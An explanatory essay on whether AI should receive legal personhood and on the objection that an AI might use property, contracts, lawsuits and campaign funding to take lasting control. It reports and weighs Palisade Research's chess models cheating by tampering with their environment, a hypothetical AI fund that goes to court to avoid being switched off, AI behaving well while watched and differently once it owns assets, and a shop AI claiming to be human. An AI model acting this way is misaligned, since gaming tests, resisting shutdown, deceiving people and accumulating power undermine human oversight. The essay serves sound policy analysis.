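# Legal personhood for AI and the fear that it would let AI take control

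## What legal personhood is and where AI stands

Legal personhood, or legal personality, is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. A legal person can own a house, sign a contract, take a neighbour to court and owe tax. Human beings, companies, universities and states have this status, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not. Lawyers have debated since the 1980s whether some of them should, and a few campaign groups now demand it.

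Some critics of legal personhood for AI expect firms to use it to escape responsibility when their software does harm, and others doubt that a machine could merit rights at all. The objection with the highest stakes, known as the existential-threat objection, is that an AI that never dies and makes better decisions than people do might use the ordinary rights of a legal person (owning property, contracting, suing, funding politics) to gain lasting control over human society. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who pictures companies with no human behind them that outdo all others, lobby politicians and sue people in court. The strength of this objection depends first on which rights a legal person gets, and these differ greatly from one kind of legal person to another.

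### A bundle of separable rights, powers and duties

Under the orthodox theory, as *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) summarises it, a legal person is a subject of legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki thinks this test is too broad. On one common account, you hold a right when somebody else's duty serves your interests. Animal-welfare statutes forbid cruelty to dogs, so dogs would hold rights and count as legal persons, but hardly any lawyer would call them that. Requiring duties as well as rights makes the test too narrow. In 2014 a New York court refused personhood to a chimpanzee because chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities, but newborn babies cannot bear them either, and they are legal persons.

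Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), instead proposes a bundle theory, in which personhood, somewhat like ownership, consists of many separate entitlements and burdens. An entity can hold some of them without the rest. Kurki divides them into passive and active personhood. Passive personhood consists of protections that others can enforce on the holder's behalf, including protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court. Active personhood adds the power to act in law without a representative, for example by signing a contract, together with responsibility for one's own crimes and other wrongs. The table compares four kinds of legal person.

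| | Adult | Infant | Company | River with legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life and body | Yes | Yes | No | Only as the statute provides |
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the statute grants it |
| Contracting and suing | Yes | Through a guardian | Through its managers | Through human guardians |
| Answering for wrongs | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the statute |

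An infant has the strongest legal protections but cannot use them without help, while a company has wide powers to act but no life or body to protect.

New Zealand treats the Whanganui River as a legal person under a 2017 statute, and Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature as a whole. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that personhood for nature has tended to bring rights without obligations, and may amount to little more than a way for people to sue on nature's behalf without first showing a stake of their own. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, denies that a river can be a legal person, whatever a legislature declares, because it lacks the kind of value that would allow anyone to owe it a duty. On this view, personhood is easier to justify for a capable AI, which could be a legal person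 even if it had no moral worth, because it could make contracts, manage assets and respond to the threat of a penalty.

The power to act also comes in degrees. Kurki's example is Finnish law on membership of religious communities. A child's custodians decide until the child is 12. From 12, nobody can change the child's membership without the child's written consent, and from 15 the child can join or leave with the custodians' consent. Adults decide alone. A person may therefore be able to block a decision, act with approval, or act freely, and Kurki uses a similar scale for AI. At the bottom, courts treat whatever the software does as the act of its owner. In the middle, somebody can cancel contracts that the AI has made. At the top, the AI needs nobody's approval. "AI personhood" could mean any of these, and the fear of a takeover applies far more to the last than to the first.

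The bundle theory blurs the border between persons and non-persons, and Kurki concedes that the orthodox theory is easier to explain and apply. The blur matters little for the question of AI and power, which depends on which powers an AI would hold and who could take them back.

### Natural persons, juristic persons and limited liability

A natural person is a human being, whom the law treats as a person because they are human. This rule is relatively recent. Slave-owning societies treated enslaved people as property, and under the English doctrine of coverture, a wife's legal status largely merged into her husband's.

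A juristic person is a non-human entity, such as a company, to which the law gives some of the rights and duties of a person. The idea goes back to ancient Rome, where cities could own property and make contracts in their own name. Medieval monasteries needed a similar status because monks could not own anything, and Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons, which could hold assets but could not be excommunicated. The English and Dutch East India Companies, founded in 1600 and 1602, were early examples of the modern business corporation. Chesterman writes that a company today can typically sue and be sued, enter into contracts, incur debt, own property and be convicted of crimes.

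Most companies also have limited liability, which means that their owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose Mary, a vet, puts €20,000 into her company, Mary Inc., which then runs up €100,000 in debts that it cannot pay. The creditors can take the company's assets but normally cannot take Mary's house. Legislators accept this because it encourages people to invest. As safeguards, they require the company to show its status in its name (with "Ltd", for instance) and let courts make the owners pay the company's debts if they abuse the arrangement.

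Limited liability is separate from legal personhood. Companies were legal persons long before limited liability became a settled rule. Historians disagree about when it emerged, and some put it as late as the 1930s. A legislature could therefore make an AI a legal person and still hold its owner liable for its debts. Chesterman expects that firms would move their riskiest business to the AI if it had limited liability too. Brakel also worries that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take decisions the firm would not dare to take itself, and allow it to fail.

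The rights of juristic persons depend on local law. Brakel distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which adds the vote and free speech. The distinction is useful, but American law already gives corporations some "thick" rights. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on corporations' election spending because they violated freedom of speech. European business corporations generally do not have such constitutional rights. An AI with only the rights of a company would therefore have more rights in the United States than in Europe.

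It is also unclear whether an AI would belong among juristic persons. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2026) starts from the three categories the law now offers: objects, fictional persons such as companies, and natural persons. An advanced AI does not fit neatly into any of them. Chesterman notes that companies are groups of human beings acting together, and their decisions can be traced to somebody. There may be no such person behind an AI's decision.

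### Two reasons for recognising new persons

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates two kinds of reason for making something a legal person, and describes the contrast as one between who can act and who ought to matter. Instrumental reasons are about usefulness to everyone else. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian and no human is clearly at fault, making the car legally responsible would let the victim sue it. If an AI produces a valuable invention, recognising the AI in law would let the patent office reward it. Inherent reasons are about moral worth. They apply when an entity deserves recognition for its own sake, as enslaved people and married women did. Chesterman thinks neither kind of reason yet justifies personhood for AI, because existing law can fill most of the gaps in responsibility and no system has shown evidence of consciousness.

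The two reasons support different bundles. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, compares an AI that the law treats like a child with one it treats like a company. The first would be protected from harm and could receive certain benefits, but could not make contracts or go to court by itself. The second would have few protections but a general capacity to contract and sue.

Legal personhood for AI could be dangerous whether the argument for it rests on usefulness or on moral worth. The argument from usefulness comes first. An AI can pay damages only if it owns something, so a proposal to compensate accident victims leads to machines with assets, and Chesterman remarks that such machines might accumulate wealth. The arrangement therefore depends on the same powers that critics fear.

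If an AI deserves personhood because it is the equal of an adult, it will have a claim to more rights than an infant has, including rights to property and contract, and perhaps to speech and the vote. Even purely passive rights could matter. Kurki imagines household robots with protections so strong that trying to shut one down would count as attempted homicide. Such a rule would remove one of the simplest ways to stop a robot, even though it would give the robot no money or vote.

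Milder legal protections would give AI no power over anybody. Kurki also imagines a Robot Welfare Act that would ban gratuitous cruelty to robots but otherwise leave their owners' rights intact, much as animal-welfare law does. A robot under that Act would have a legal status without being a legal person.

The threat argument therefore depends on which rights and duties personhood would give an AI and on how capable the AI is. The motive for granting personhood settles neither, since a machine may be useful, or may deserve moral concern, and still be dangerous. When Chesterman turns to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in almost every field, he focuses less on usefulness or moral concern than on whether human law would still have authority.

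### The present position

For now, AI systems "remain tools and property", in Chesterman's words, and the people and companies that make and use them are responsible for what the systems do. This is true even when the software acts unsupervised. Investment banks, for example, run trading programs that buy and sell too fast for a human to approve each deal. Kurki explains that every trade is still the bank's, so the bank owns what the program buys and must honour a bad bargain. American law on electronic transactions also upholds contracts made by software, without treating the software as a party to them.

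A somewhat looser arrangement would treat the AI as the bank's representative, much as an employee with limited authority can be. The bank might then escape a contract if the AI had exceeded its authority. Neither arrangement requires the AI to be a person.

Several announcements have suggested that some AI systems are already legal persons. Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot, Sophia, in 2017, which Chesterman dismisses as a gimmick. A Hong Kong investment firm said in 2014 that it had appointed a program, Vital, to its board, but Hong Kong law did not recognise the appointment, and the firm's managing partner later conceded that Vital had only had observer status.

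In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The EU has not created such a status, and Novelli and colleagues find that its rules on privacy, liability and cybersecurity now tend to hinder the idea.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised legal personality for AI as a "radical" possibility, but its paper made no proposals for reform, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Idaho and Utah have passed exclusion laws, which declare that AI cannot be a legal person. These laws change little for now because AI systems already had no legal rights or responsibilities, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*.

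### An AI as a person and an AI in charge of one

Making an AI a legal person is different from letting an AI run a company, which is already a legal person. Both matter for the existential-threat objection. When an AI runs a company, the company owns the property and signs the contracts. The AI only decides what the company does, and it can legally remain a tool.

Kurki distinguishes the two by whether anyone can undo the arrangement. If a bank sets up a subsidiary and puts an AI in charge, the bank can dismiss the AI at any time, so the AI is not a legal person, just as a Roman slave who managed a fund for his master was not. If the AI gained complete and irrevocable control of the company, Kurki would call it a legal person in its own right, even if no legislature had declared it one.

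Public debate often conflates the two. In June 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina announced a bill for "non-human corporations". *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación” en inteligencia* (Culshaw, 2026) described it in September, when it was still in committee, as granting legal personality to artificial intelligence. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* (2026) describes a more limited bill, under which the new kind of company would need a human administrator to oversee it and would itself be liable for any damage its AI caused.

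## The existential-threat objection, premise by premise

A few days after Milei's announcement, Harari replied in the *Financial Times* that governments should not grant AI legal personhood. The exchange brought the existential-threat objection to a wide public, though versions of it had circulated since at least 2018. Its supporters seldom set it out step by step, and they do not all rely on the same steps. In full, it has five premises:

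1. AI will make better decisions than skilled humans in the tasks by which people win wealth and influence.
2. AI does not die, so its holdings and aims never have to pass to a successor.
3. Legal personhood would supply powers, such as owning property, contracting, suing and funding politics, that an AI could convert into control over people.
4. Some AI systems would use these powers against human interests.
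5. The sanctions that restrain other legal persons would not restrain an AI.

The conclusion is that legal personhood for AI raises the risk of a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems.

Superior decisions and immortality can partly substitute for each other. An AI that invested only as well as a good fund manager could still grow very rich over centuries, and a brilliant one might need only a decade. Premises 3 and 4 have no such substitutes. If legal rights did not lead to control, personhood would add nothing to the danger, and if every AI served people well, its power would threaten nobody. Premise 5 matters because the law does not normally rely on good intentions. Greedy people and ruthless companies can own property, but they face penalties if they break the rules.

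The conclusion is only that personhood *raises* the risk, so an AI with legal rights should be compared with the same AI without them. Without rights, it might still gain power by hacking, by persuasion or through a human who signs on its behalf. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who made the objection early, concedes in *Human Indignity* (2018) that successful attacks on the legal system would probably do less harm than a malevolent superintelligence could do directly. Chesterman adds that a superintelligence might foresee and defeat any attempt to limit it. An AI that strong would have little need for legal ownership. The objection is strongest for a weaker AI that can beat people in business but still depends on courts and banks to respect what it owns.

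A legislator could accept the whole argument and still favour some legal status for AI. To refuse every status, the argument needs a further premise:

6. No narrower rule would be enough to contain the risk.

Several narrower rules are possible. Chesterman describes one that would let an AI act on behalf of humans but never in its own name, so that responsibility always led back to a person. Brensing (2026) goes further, proposing limited personhood for advanced AI inside a two-tier corporate structure that ties the system to a set purpose. Either might fail, but showing that AI with full rights would be dangerous does not show that AI under these narrower rules would be.

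### How the versions differ

Yampolskiy's version uses all of the first five premises. It starts from a possible loophole in American company law that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern identified. A person sets up a limited liability company, writes into its rules that software will make its decisions, and then withdraws, leaving a company with no human members. The result is an algorithmic entity, which is a company or similar legal entity that software controls without human direction.

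In *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* (2018), written for general readers, Yampolskiy describes how such an entity might rise. It earns money by managing investments, setting prices and automating work, and it never has to divide its fortune among heirs. (The academic paper also calculates what a million dollars would become after 150 years.) It then funds the campaigns of politicians, who help put friendly judges on the Supreme Court, and these politicians and judges extend the rights of AI. It could also act as its own lawyer, and Yampolskiy expects it to search the law for loopholes as hackers search software for bugs, and to overwhelm its opponents with lawsuits.

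Most of these steps are lawful, at least in the United States, so the police would have no obvious moment to intervene. Yampolskiy thought a law excluding AI from personhood might be desirable but was unlikely, because it would require changing company law in many jurisdictions. Idaho and Utah have since passed such laws, but the change he had in mind was much broader.

Josh Harlan makes a less dramatic version of the argument in *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (The Hill, 2025). He thinks people worry too much about AI escaping human control and too little about the legal environment in which it will operate. In his account, AI systems gradually acquire property, contracts and financial assets until they are an economic force that people cannot easily challenge. He borrows a distinction from the entrepreneur Peter Reinhardt between people who work "above the API"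 and those who work "below" it. An API is a set of rules that lets programs communicate with each other. Uber drivers work below it because software gives them instructions and can replace them at little cost. If the software also owned the business, the people below it would have no human employer to appeal to.

Harlan's scenario is easier to believe than a coup because it requires no rebellion. But economic power does not by itself amount to control. Governments still tax and regulate pension funds and oil companies, which are also hard to challenge. For the scenario to end in a permanent loss of control, wealth would have to disable the government, and Yampolskiy's story about campaign money is one attempt to explain how.

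Harari has made the objection twice at length. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he argued that AI is an agent and not a tool (Digital Watch transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but AI is like a knife that decides for itself. Companies, rivers and some Hindu gods are already legal persons, he said, but in practice human executives or trustees have always made their decisions. An AI could soon run a bank account, file a lawsuit or manage a company without any such human.

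Harari's talk makes two further points that Yampolskiy's papers do not develop. First, if the United States recognised millions of AI persons, every other country would have to admit their companies or cut itself off from part of the American economy. Second, Harari imagines AI systems inventing financial devices too complex for any human to understand. People would then be like horses, who can see their owner exchanging them for gold coins but cannot grasp what money is. They might keep every legal power to overrule the machines and still have no idea when to use it. People would then have lost control without AI seizing power, although this could also happen if banks used such software as a mere tool.

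Harari ended the talk by asking the leaders in the room whether they would recognise AI systems as legal persons, and he left the answer to them. In an interview at Davos he was firmly against it, according to the commentary *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*. He set out his reasons in a June article titled "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He accepts that companies run by AI could create enormous wealth, but worries that personhood is an all-purpose key that would open the financial and political systems along with the economy (the phrase is translated in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa*). A government that wanted only the new businesses would also get the lawsuits and campaign donations.

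Milei had cited the Dutch East India Company as a model of what legal invention can achieve. In the Italian translation of the article, *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), Harari uses the same example against him. In 1619 the company captured the port of Jayakarta, now Jakarta, burned it and built Batavia in its place as the capital of an Asian empire run for its shareholders. Harari fears that a country which recognises AI persons could become an "AI-state", whose people live under non-human companies and find it even harder to rebel. *Milei, Harari y las ficciones que construyeron el mundo*, an essay in the same Argentine newspaper, replies that the company burned Jayakarta because conquest was a legitimate business in an age of empire, not because its investors had limited liability. The reply is fair as history. Batavia shows what a company can do where no state restrains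 it, so the comparison supports Harari's argument only if AI companies could weaken the states that restrain companies today.

Harari also disagrees with Yampolskiy about whether an AI-run company can die. Yampolskiy calls such companies "effectively immortal" and sees them as dangerous partly because they have endless time to grow. Harari thinks bankruptcy would end such a company, and he expects an AI to do almost anything to avoid it. Both could be right about different systems, but an AI that doesn't fear its end would call for different laws than one desperate to postpone it.

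In August 2026 Harari added that AI systems might soon sway the public debate about their own rights by using what they know about individual users, according to the OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026). This would make delay risky, since AI systems might influence a later legislature's decision about their rights. But a chatbot can persuade people without having legal rights, so refusing personhood would not remove this danger.

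Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, sees the gravest problems in the "thick" rights of citizens, such as voting and free speech, while Harlan and Harari already fear the "thin" rights of companies, such as owning property and making contracts. Brakel argues that an AI can become millions of near-identical copies overnight, all with much the same interests. If each copy had a vote, elections would mean little, and if each had a right to free speech, they could easily flood public debate. This difference matters for premise 6, because a legislature could safely give AI a company's rights and stop there if the danger lies in votes and speech, but should withhold those rights if it lies in property and contracts.

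Philosophers have made the objection too. In *Are superintelligent robots entitled to human rights?* (2022), John-Stewart Gordon accepts that superintelligent robots might deserve human rights, and perhaps a higher moral and legal status than ordinary adults, because of their greater psychological capacities. But he argues that it might be necessary to limit their otherwise justified claims to keep humans from becoming endangered or extinct. Most critics of AI personhood say that machines have no claim to rights, whereas the limits Gordon describes would wrong the robots for the sake of human survival.

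Denying AI rights because of the threat alone is an uncomfortable position. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum, whom *Tool or Colleague?* quotes, felt that refusing AI rights because they did not suit human interests resembled the reasoning of American slave owners. He eventually rejected the comparison, and preventing extinction is different from protecting an income. But slave owners also said that emancipation would endanger them. Anyone who relies on the threat alone therefore needs good evidence that it is real, especially for the premise about what AI would want.

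### Why an AI might act against human interests

The simplest way for an AI to end up with harmful aims is for somebody to give them to it. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, writes that a person might set up an algorithmic entity to commit terrorism, to benefit some cause, or to escape liability by telling the software to make money and letting it choose how. LoPucki also includes curiosity as a motive, since people have spent time and money releasing computer viruses that earned them nothing. Yampolskiy adds that a company's software could be guided by almost any idea, including a religion, an economic doctrine or a joke. The company might keep pursuing the idea after its founder had lost interest or died.

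An AI might also serve some people faithfully at the expense of others. Harari told the Davos audience that AI systems would probably be loyal to a company or government across the ocean, most likely in China or the United States. They might affect the country that admitted them much as they would if they had hostile aims of their own, but someone abroad would still control them.

An AI could have harmful aims that nobody intended. Chesterman uses the standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of an AI whose task is to make paperclips. If it is capable enough and its instructions set no limit, it will turn more and more of the world's resources into paperclips and could devastate humanity by doing its job efficiently. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that people do not want. The paperclip machine is misaligned because its designers left nearly everything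 else they cared about out of its instructions. Chesterman notes that smaller errors could also be catastrophic, even if they fell far short of ending the world. A system that put slightly too much weight on efficiency over dignity, or on surveillance over autonomy, could erode democratic norms.

An AI therefore doesn't need malice to harm people. If an AI owned a property fund and its only aim was to raise the fund's value, it might buy most of the flats in a city and put up the rents. If the council proposed a limit on rents, the AI would pay for a campaign against it. If someone proposed to switch the AI off, it would go to court, because a fund without a manager would lose value. It would bear the tenants no ill will, but their welfare would not be part of its aim. It would seek money and protect its own survival because both help with almost any aim. LoPucki calls this quality ruthlessness.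 An AI may fully understand what it does to people and be indifferent to it, so it can consider options that nearly any human manager would rule out.

Human landlords have done most of these things, but other concerns, such as family, reputation and fear of prison, usually restrain them before the harm becomes extreme. Someone would have to successfully build equivalent concerns into an AI.

Harari's evidence that capable systems ignore limits is an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. It set AI models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to play against a powerful chess program. When the models were losing, they often cheated by tampering with the game's software environment. Harari asks readers to imagine that the game is business competition and the environment is their country. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an AI may pursue a goal by means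 its users never intended, but it does not show that the models wanted power or that they would treat a country's laws as they treated the game's software.

Many researchers consider the danger real. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, hold that AI systems with human-level abilities will be misaligned "by default" and will compete strategically with people. They report that leading AI researchers agree such a conflict could lead to catastrophic violence, and they argue that existing law makes the conflict more likely. According to Chesterman, by late 2025 about 68,000 people had signed a statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Neither the agreement nor the statement includes a probability, and "could" is compatible with anything from one chance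 in ten thousand to one in two.

The main doubt is whether dangerous AI is likely, rather than merely possible. Yampolskiy appeals to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If this is true, a brilliant AI need not be kind, but it does not follow that it will probably be dangerous, because developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems to be useful to customers and have good commercial reasons to withdraw those that misbehave.

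The objection can withstand this doubt because premise 4 covers only *some* AI systems. A law that recognised AI persons would include badly made ones, and a system might behave well while its developers were watching but differently once it owned assets. Still, a few harmful systems would have to compete with many equally clever ones that served people. Premise 4 is easy to accept if it means that somebody will eventually launch an AI with bad aims, because the motives LoPucki describes are ordinary human ones. But the threat to humanity as a whole depends on such a system being among the most powerful, which is much less certain.

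### Three other objections

Critics often combine the existential threat with other complaints about AI personhood. Yampolskiy's paper treats human dignity and human safety as parts of one case. John Ehrett, a lawyer, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) that American law traditionally reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. That argument is more about dignity than danger. Ehrett also points to Ohio's House Bill 469, which would deny AI systems both legal personhood and consciousness in a single sentence. Keeping these objections separate matters because they call for different remedies. For example, a rule that owners must always pay for damage caused by their AI systems would address a complaint about liability but not one about takeover.

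Suppose a carmaker registers each of its driverless cars as a legal person. One of them injures a cyclist, and the company says the car must pay. Chesterman calls such liability an empty formality if the car owns nothing. The cyclist has a real grievance, but a car that has no money and can only drive is no danger to civilisation. The cyclist would be just as badly off if the car had feelings but no money, so the problem doesn't depend on consciousness. It isn't an insult to human dignity either, because the company could avoid paying in the same way through a subsidiary with no assets.

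The objection from consciousness matters most when people demand rights for an AI's own sake. Brakel mentions the users who campaigned in early 2026 to stop OpenAI from replacing its 4o model, some of whom thought replacing it was cruel. A legislature could respond to such a campaign by giving a companion chatbot one right, to be free from cruel treatment, which a human guardian could enforce in court. If the chatbot feels nothing, the right would protect nobody, which is a good reason not to create it. But the chatbot would have no money and no power to act, its developer would remain liable for any harm, and every human would still have far stronger protection than the chatbot.

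Yampolskiy's example shows how legal personhood for software could offend human dignity. The company loophole doesn't require the software to be intelligent. It could be a few "if" statements that buy and sell shares, a program that decides at random or a simulation of an amoeba. In a country that restricts its citizens' speech or religion, a company run by such software might have more freedom than they do, and they could reasonably feel humiliated. Saudi women objected on similar grounds when their government gave citizenship to the robot Sophia. But a simulated amoeba would not take over the world. If its founder agreed to cover all its debts, nobody would lose money because of it, and its lack of consciousness would not distinguish it from any other company.

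Gordon's superintelligent robot is the opposite case. Suppose that it is conscious, that its moral claim to rights is at least as good as a human being's, and that it is rich enough to pay for any damage it does. Recognising it as a legal person would not shield its makers from liability or give rights to a mere thing, but the robot might still use its property and lawsuits to push humanity aside. Yampolskiy would also see an indignity in people losing their jobs and standing to a superior machine, but they could lose both to a machine without legal rights.

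## What superior decision-making means and how far AI has it

Premise 1, that AI will make better decisions than skilled humans, covers at least six abilities needed to win wealth and influence. The owner of a growing business forecasts demand, invests spare cash, runs daily operations, negotiates with suppliers, looks for gaps in the law that favour the firm, and persuades customers and officials. A person or an AI can be excellent at one of these and very bad at another.

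A person who forecasts rainfall only has to describe the world, and the forecast doesn't affect the rain. A negotiator faces somebody who wants the opposite result and changes tactics when the first ones fail. A shop manager depends on other people to carry out instructions. Some abilities are also easier to train than others. Developers can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem at once and repeat the exercise millions of times, but they need months to learn whether a shop chose its stock well, and they can't rerun those months.

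AI test results are uneven in this way. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes an experiment that connected ten leading models to live currency markets. The models that were best at reasoning, answering questions or writing code were not necessarily the best traders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for its newest model, shows the model scoring nearly twice as high as its closest rival at freelance work but coming second to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows. But Fable 5.2 beat its predecessor on every test that both took, so the separate abilities tend to improve together, though at different speeds.

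### Paid work and running a business

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how well AI does paid work. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI gets the same brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the original. The AI succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

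In October 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

But the designers left out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose success only shows later, such as improving a website's place in search results. Anyone trying to build a business empire needs to do all of these. Somebody else has also made the hardest commercial decisions before the work starts, by finding the client, agreeing the price and deciding what is worth making. An AI that scored 100% would be an excellent freelancer, and most of those have little power.

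Tests in which an AI runs a whole business cover more of those earlier decisions. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that at first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees goad it into steep discounts. *Wall Street Journal* reporters later manipulated a similar vending-machine AI into giving away its entire stock.

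Andon Labs, the start-up that worked on both machines, then had an AI run a real shop. It took a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave the AI, called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. Five months later, $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers and little worth buying, and who said sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. The clerk still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

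It is hard to know how much of the loss to blame on Luna's judgement, because nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would account for nearly all of the loss if Luna pays the rent. Another of Andon Labs' AIs, Mona, seems to have had a better start at a café in Stockholm. But PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café after only two weeks, when curiosity alone can bring in customers.

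A simulation allows fairer comparisons. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, set prices, deal with late deliveries and refund unhappy customers. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

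The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate AI would need almost five more years to reach the human figure, though the jump on the Remote Labor Index suggests that progress may not stay so steady. The human figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not the result of people playing the game. The simulation also doesn't include the risk of a better-funded competitor opening nearby.

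### Forecasting and investing

AI comes closest to satisfying premise 1 in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and many AI bots give probabilities for the same events, such as whether a company will file to sell shares by a certain date. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares them with the professionals' combined forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

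| | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots' score against professionals | −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.25 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is too small to show that the humans were better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935, which means two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart more than nine times in ten. The best individuals still have an edge, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

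Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on a different test, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of prediction.

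That second result has drawn criticism. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, objects that these people worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they do better in teams. The Metaculus tournaments avoid the time gap because the humans and the bots forecast in the same season, and their results also point to near-parity.

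The harder problem is that these tests leave out some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several on which nobody has yet shown that AI matches the best humans. One is the conditional question: if this happens, how likely is that? About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these. Another is the causal question of what an action would bring about. A model could predict every election correctly and still be unable to work out how to change a result. Anyone who wants power needs answers to both kinds of question, because the value of funding a candidate or cutting a price depends on what would follow.

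Long-range forecasts are largely untested, since researchers would have to wait decades for the answers. Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, but AI then solved one.

An investor has to meet a higher standard than a forecaster. To profit from a prediction, an AI must beat the market price, which already reflects what everyone else expects. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the market price for some of its questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 reliably improved on it. An AI can therefore equal the best human forecasters and still tell a trader nothing useful beyond the market price.

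Trading contests have mostly gone badly for AI. The start-up Nof1 ran four two-week contests, giving eight leading models $10,000 each per contest to trade American technology stocks. Overall, the models lost about a third of the money and made a profit in only six of 32 results (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). In HKU Business School's currency experiment, where each model traded for six weeks starting with $100,000, results ranged from a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1%.

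Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to separate skill from luck. They had ten models trade Chinese shares on past data and disguised the companies so that the models could not remember what had happened to them. Five of the ten beat the main index, and the best returned 85.3% while the index rose 36.9%. But a portfolio may do well because it holds a type of share that is popular at the time. After the researchers removed such effects, only Claude Opus 4.7 had gained from picking individual shares, by 0.2%, according to Klement on Investing's *AI cannot pick stocks*.

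These contests are short, most of the models in them are no longer the newest, and none had the private research or fast execution of a large hedge fund. Failures may also be publicized more than successes. In a blog quoted by ThinkAdvisor, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, says he expects people whose AI trading starts to work to keep quiet at first, because a profitable method would earn them more than publicity. The failures in public contests therefore don't rule out success elsewhere.

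Some people do report profits. One developer at Preseen, a forecasting start-up, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, according to Hindustan Times. But when a great many people gamble, a few will have spectacular records by chance. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports a more ordinary gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

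### Bargaining, persuasion and gaps in the law

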